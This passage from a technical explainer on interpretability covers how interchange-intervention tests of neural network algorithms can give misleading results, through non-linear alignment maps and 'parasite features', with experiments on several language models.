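Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test tells us nothing if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. For any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some alignment map then gives perfect accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
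- No layer gives two different inputs the same representation.
- At every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for at least one vector.
- The network has room for a separate coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

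Pimentel, a co-author of this paper, had earlier used the second assumption to show that BERT's vectors contain as much information as the sentence. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy it almost surely, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can in practice produce all their tokens.

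The proof relies on a map that assigns new coordinates to the representations that actually occur. Suppose there are four inputs and a two-dimensional layer. The map could give the four representations the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate alone then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable the algorithm computes from the input.

If input 1 is the base and input 3 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 1), which doesn't belong to any input. The map's inverse can therefore send (3, 1) to any unused vector, and the proof uses one for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof uses the same method for the other 11 mixed pairs. The resulting map is invertible, but it passes every test only because it stores a vector chosen to give the right answer for each mixed pair.

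There are still enough vectors for the map when there are infinitely many inputs. Because the network is continuous, if a vector clearly produces some answer, all the vectors in a small region around it do too. That region contains uncountably many vectors, while there are only countably many mixed pairs. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to pass on information about earlier variables.

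The assumption that the network answers correctly matters only when nothing is swapped, because $\phi$ and its inverse then cancel and the network gives its usual answer. When the swap is between different inputs, the map can supply the right answer even if the network is wrong about both. An interchange score above the network's own accuracy is therefore a sign that the map is computing part of the answer.

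The proof does not apply exactly to any real network, because a real network's coordinates have limited precision. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so it cannot identify every possible text. Sutter and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, a question they tested separately.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

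They began with the task of comparing two pairs, which a small network with three layers of 16 units solved with more than 99% accuracy. They tested three classes of alignment map: individual neurons, rotations and an invertible neural network. Accuracy with rotations was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as Geiger and others had also found, but accuracy with the invertible network was close to perfect in every layer.

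The earlier result about where the network seems to store its comparisons depends on the class of maps used. The linear result is still informative, because the network may have already combined the two comparisons into its answer by the third layer, and a powerful map that recovers them separately could be undoing that combination.

Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test at several stages of training. Before training, the most complex map already reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer. The accuracy of simpler maps rose gradually as the network learned the task.

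All three classes of map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step from the copy and the other three objects. Accuracy stayed around 50%, about chance for two possible answers. Further experiments suggested that the representations contained the identity of the first object but that the invertible network was too small to use it. The maps that researchers can train may therefore not work for every algorithm the theorem covers.

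The second task was closer to ordinary language. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. It outputs the other person's name. Replacing the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

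Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and accuracy was perfect on all the untrained ones. Accuracy was lower on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because their representations had collapsed towards a few directions late in training.

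The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Its results at different stages of training depended on the depth of the alignment map:

- The eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training.
- The four-layer map was similar but did noticeably worse at step 1,000, when the model may have been mostly ignoring context.
- The one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training advanced.
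- The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

The test distinguishes a model that performs the task from one with random weights when the map is linear, but not when it has eight layers. This is the strongest evidence for restricting maps to linear ones.

The evidence is less clear on whether linearity itself makes the difference. The shallow non-linear maps also needed a trained model to reach perfect accuracy, so a limit on the map's size may be enough. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests it too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to read the results as support for the linear representation hypothesis but can't justify this intuition formally.

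### New names

The maps worked on sentences that were not in the training data, but those sentences contained the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test set was low, so the maps' success on new sentences does not seem to rule out simple memorisation.

An alignment map can learn to produce each name without finding anything the model uses to choose between names, much as a part-of-speech probe can memorise words. Arora and others had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions for this reason.

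Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such tests. A researcher can catch a map that has memorised its training names by testing it on names left out of training. But this is a fair test of the network only if a map that has found a real variable would also work on new names, which may require a lot of varied training data.

### A variable that the network ignores

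A linear map can pass the interchange test for the wrong reason, even though it can't contain an arbitrary table of answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) illustrates this with a false grammar rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so no intervention should provide evidence that it does.

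Suppose a layer stores two numbers. The first, $n$, is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and the later layers use it to choose the verb. The second, $g$, is −1 for men and +1 for women, and the later layers ignore it. Now take the coordinates

$$z_1 = n + c\,g, \qquad z_2 = g,$$

where $c$ is any constant. This map is linear, and it is invertible because $n = z_1 - c\,z_2$. Swapping $z_1$ between a base and a source changes the base's $n$ to

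$$n' = (n_{\text{source}} + c\,g_{\text{source}}) - c\,g_{\text{base}} = n_{\text{source}} + c\,\Delta g,$$

where $\Delta g$ is the difference in gender. If both inputs have the same $n$, the swap changes it by $c\,\Delta g$, which can be as large as one likes.

For example, "the man" and "the woman" are both singular, so let $n$ be −1 for both, and let $c$ be 2. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, $n$ becomes $-1 + 2 \times 2 = 3$, and the network chooses a plural verb. If we swap them, $n$ becomes −5 and the verb stays singular. Gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender.

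Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Their general proof uses slightly different coordinates, which in this example would be $g$ and $n - c\,g$. Swapping the first coordinate adds $c\,\Delta g$ to the base's $n$, whatever the source's $n$ is, so the swap transfers only gender.

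The trick doesn't work with every value of $c$ if gender varies within each group. Suppose men range from −1.1 to −0.9 and women from 0.9 to 1.1. A swap between a man and a woman has a $\Delta g$ of at least 1.8, so $c$ has to be above about 0.56 to make a singular verb plural. A swap between two men can have a $\Delta g$ of up to 0.2, so $c$ has to be below 5 to leave the verb alone. The theorem requires a value of $c$ that meets both conditions, which is easy to find when the two groups are compact and far apart.

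For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the network's answer does not change. The unchanged answer matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention. The network does not meet this condition for the false grammar rule, since it uses singular verbs for women. In the experiments on this rule, Sutter and colleagues therefore counted an unchanged verb as correct when both subjects had the same gender.

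### How far a rotation can move the output

A rotation can't amplify the ignored variable in this way. Suppose the swapped coordinate lies at an angle $\theta$ to the $n$ axis, along the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If the inputs differ only in gender, the swap changes $n$ by

$$\Delta g\,\sin\theta\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta g}{2}\sin 2\theta.$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals $\Delta g/2$. (Swapping several rotated coordinates together doesn't raise the limit, because no off-diagonal entry of an orthogonal projection can exceed 1/2.)

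With gender at ±1, a rotation can therefore move $n$ from −1 to 0 at most, which isn't enough to make the verb clearly plural. But if the layer stores gender at ±3, the same rotation moves $n$ to 2. A rotation is safe only if the variable the network ignores is not much larger than the one it uses. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions of this kind.

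Invertible linear maps have no such limit because $c$ can be as large as needed. Both classes are linear, so the difference between them comes from the size of the weights.

### Parasites in language models

Sutter and colleagues searched for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the representation space, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. They then swapped the first of these two coordinates.

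The maps for the false grammar rule were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on another 50. For each model's best layer, the table gives the score converted to the factor by which a swap typically multiplies the odds of the wanted verb form against the original one.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation with a linear map on two coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 8 | 17 |

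In Pythia 1B, the more flexible maps also had strong effects, while rotations were less consistent. A flexible map for real subject-verb agreement in the same model multiplied the odds by about 74, so the false rule works less well than a true one, but well enough to mislead someone who has no true rule for comparison. In GPT-2 medium, restricting the map to rotations gave no protection against this.

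The result on addition is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed that models use a carry. Llama 3.1 8B answers 91 when asked to add 27 and 64. Adding 18 and 11 produces no carry, so swapping in the carry from that problem should change the answer to 81. The more flexible map mentioned earlier, trained on 34,400 pairs, appeared to make this change at layer 20.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Nothing in arithmetic connects the carry to these changes, but every map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a carry, because the test would probably have succeeded either way. The result doesn't prove that the change by 10 is spurious, since a map could misuse a real carry to change the answer by 7.

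Parasite features can also generalise to new words. In another experiment on Llama, sentences described food or entertainment with either positive or negative adjectives, and the model had to name the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment producing "positive" and food producing "negative". On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swaps between topics made the intended answer 37 times as likely relative to the other answer.

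The model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that changes the sentiment, but only the map connects the two. Because the map connects them in the same way for every word, a test on new words would not expose it, although such a test exposed the maps that had memorised names.

### Checking for parasites

Sutter and colleagues propose examining the whole plane formed by the two coordinates the linear map applies to. They moved randomly chosen inputs to points across this plane and recorded how the model's output changed.

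In the grammar example, gender can be the horizontal axis of this plane and number the vertical axis. Sentences about a man and sentences about a woman lie side by side in the lower half, where the model chooses singular verbs. Moving a sentence from left to right doesn't affect the verb, but moving it into the upper half makes the verb plural. For a real feature, each input lies in the region that produces its own output. For example, sentences with singular subjects lie where the model chooses singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lie where it chooses plural ones.

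Both the false grammar rule and the carry showed the first pattern, in which one direction separated the two groups and another separated the outputs. Real subject-verb agreement showed the second pattern. This comparison shows that the method can detect a real feature.

A simpler check is to swap both coordinates instead of one. In the grammar example, the man's sentence then receives both gender and number from the woman's sentence. Both sentences are singular, so the verb stays singular and the apparent effect of gender disappears. The effect of a real feature should remain.

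Another check is to remove the two dimensions and see whether the model can still do the task. For the carry, this left accuracy on addition at 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The carry dimensions therefore seem to matter slightly more than random ones, but far less than one would expect if addition depended on them. Sutter and colleagues warn that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't rule out that the model uses these dimensions.

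This evidence is needed because the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term Sutter and colleagues do not define precisely. They offer two conditions, either of which should usually be enough. Either the two directions concern unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along one does not affect how the model responds to the other. A carry and a change in the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so the case against the carry has to rely on the second condition and the checks.

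### Which maps should count?

Researchers had already debated a similar problem in 2024. Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two directions at right angles. The inputs' representations differ along the first direction, but it has no effect on the output. They don't differ along the second, but moving a representation along it would change the output. Swapping the representations' components along a direction halfway between the two changes the model's behaviour as expected, although the model normally uses neither direction for this purpose.

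According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues considered these interventions unfaithful because they use directions that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that real features can also lie partly along such directions. For example, suppose a change in a feature always moves a representation by (1, 1), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Swapping along (1, 1) uses an ignored direction, but it does exactly what the feature normally does. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.)

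The earlier illusion involves a direction the model ignores, whereas parasite features involve unrelated directions that the model may use. The direction for number is normally active, and the direction for gender may be useful elsewhere, for instance in choosing between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case of parasite features. They think linking two unrelated directions makes an intervention unfaithful, wherever the directions lie.

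Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of maps to the older philosophical question of when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. An early answer required only that the system's states could be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps of the two correspond. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match the computation.

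Geiger and colleagues make the causal requirement precise by requiring the mapping to give the right results under interventions too. The theorem about unrestricted maps is a new triviality argument against this stricter standard. If the map may rearrange the representation space in any way, the right causal relations are also easy to find, at least when the interventions only swap values that occur on real inputs.

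Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that lax rules may lead to too many claims about what a system represents. Their test for choosing between maps is whether a map helps predict what the system will do on new inputs, as mentioned in the discussion of the Othello board.

The table of answers in the theorem's proof would fail this standard because it makes no predictions about inputs outside the table. Parasite features can also fail it, but only if the predictions cover new kinds of intervention as well as new inputs. The sentiment map predicted the results of its own kind of swap even for new words. The false grammar rule wrongly predicts what happens when someone swaps both coordinates of the plane.

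Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper advises restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to believe the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Their 2026 paper recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check the results for parasites. The interchange test cannot easily settle whether a feature is linear, because researchers have to choose a class of maps before running it.
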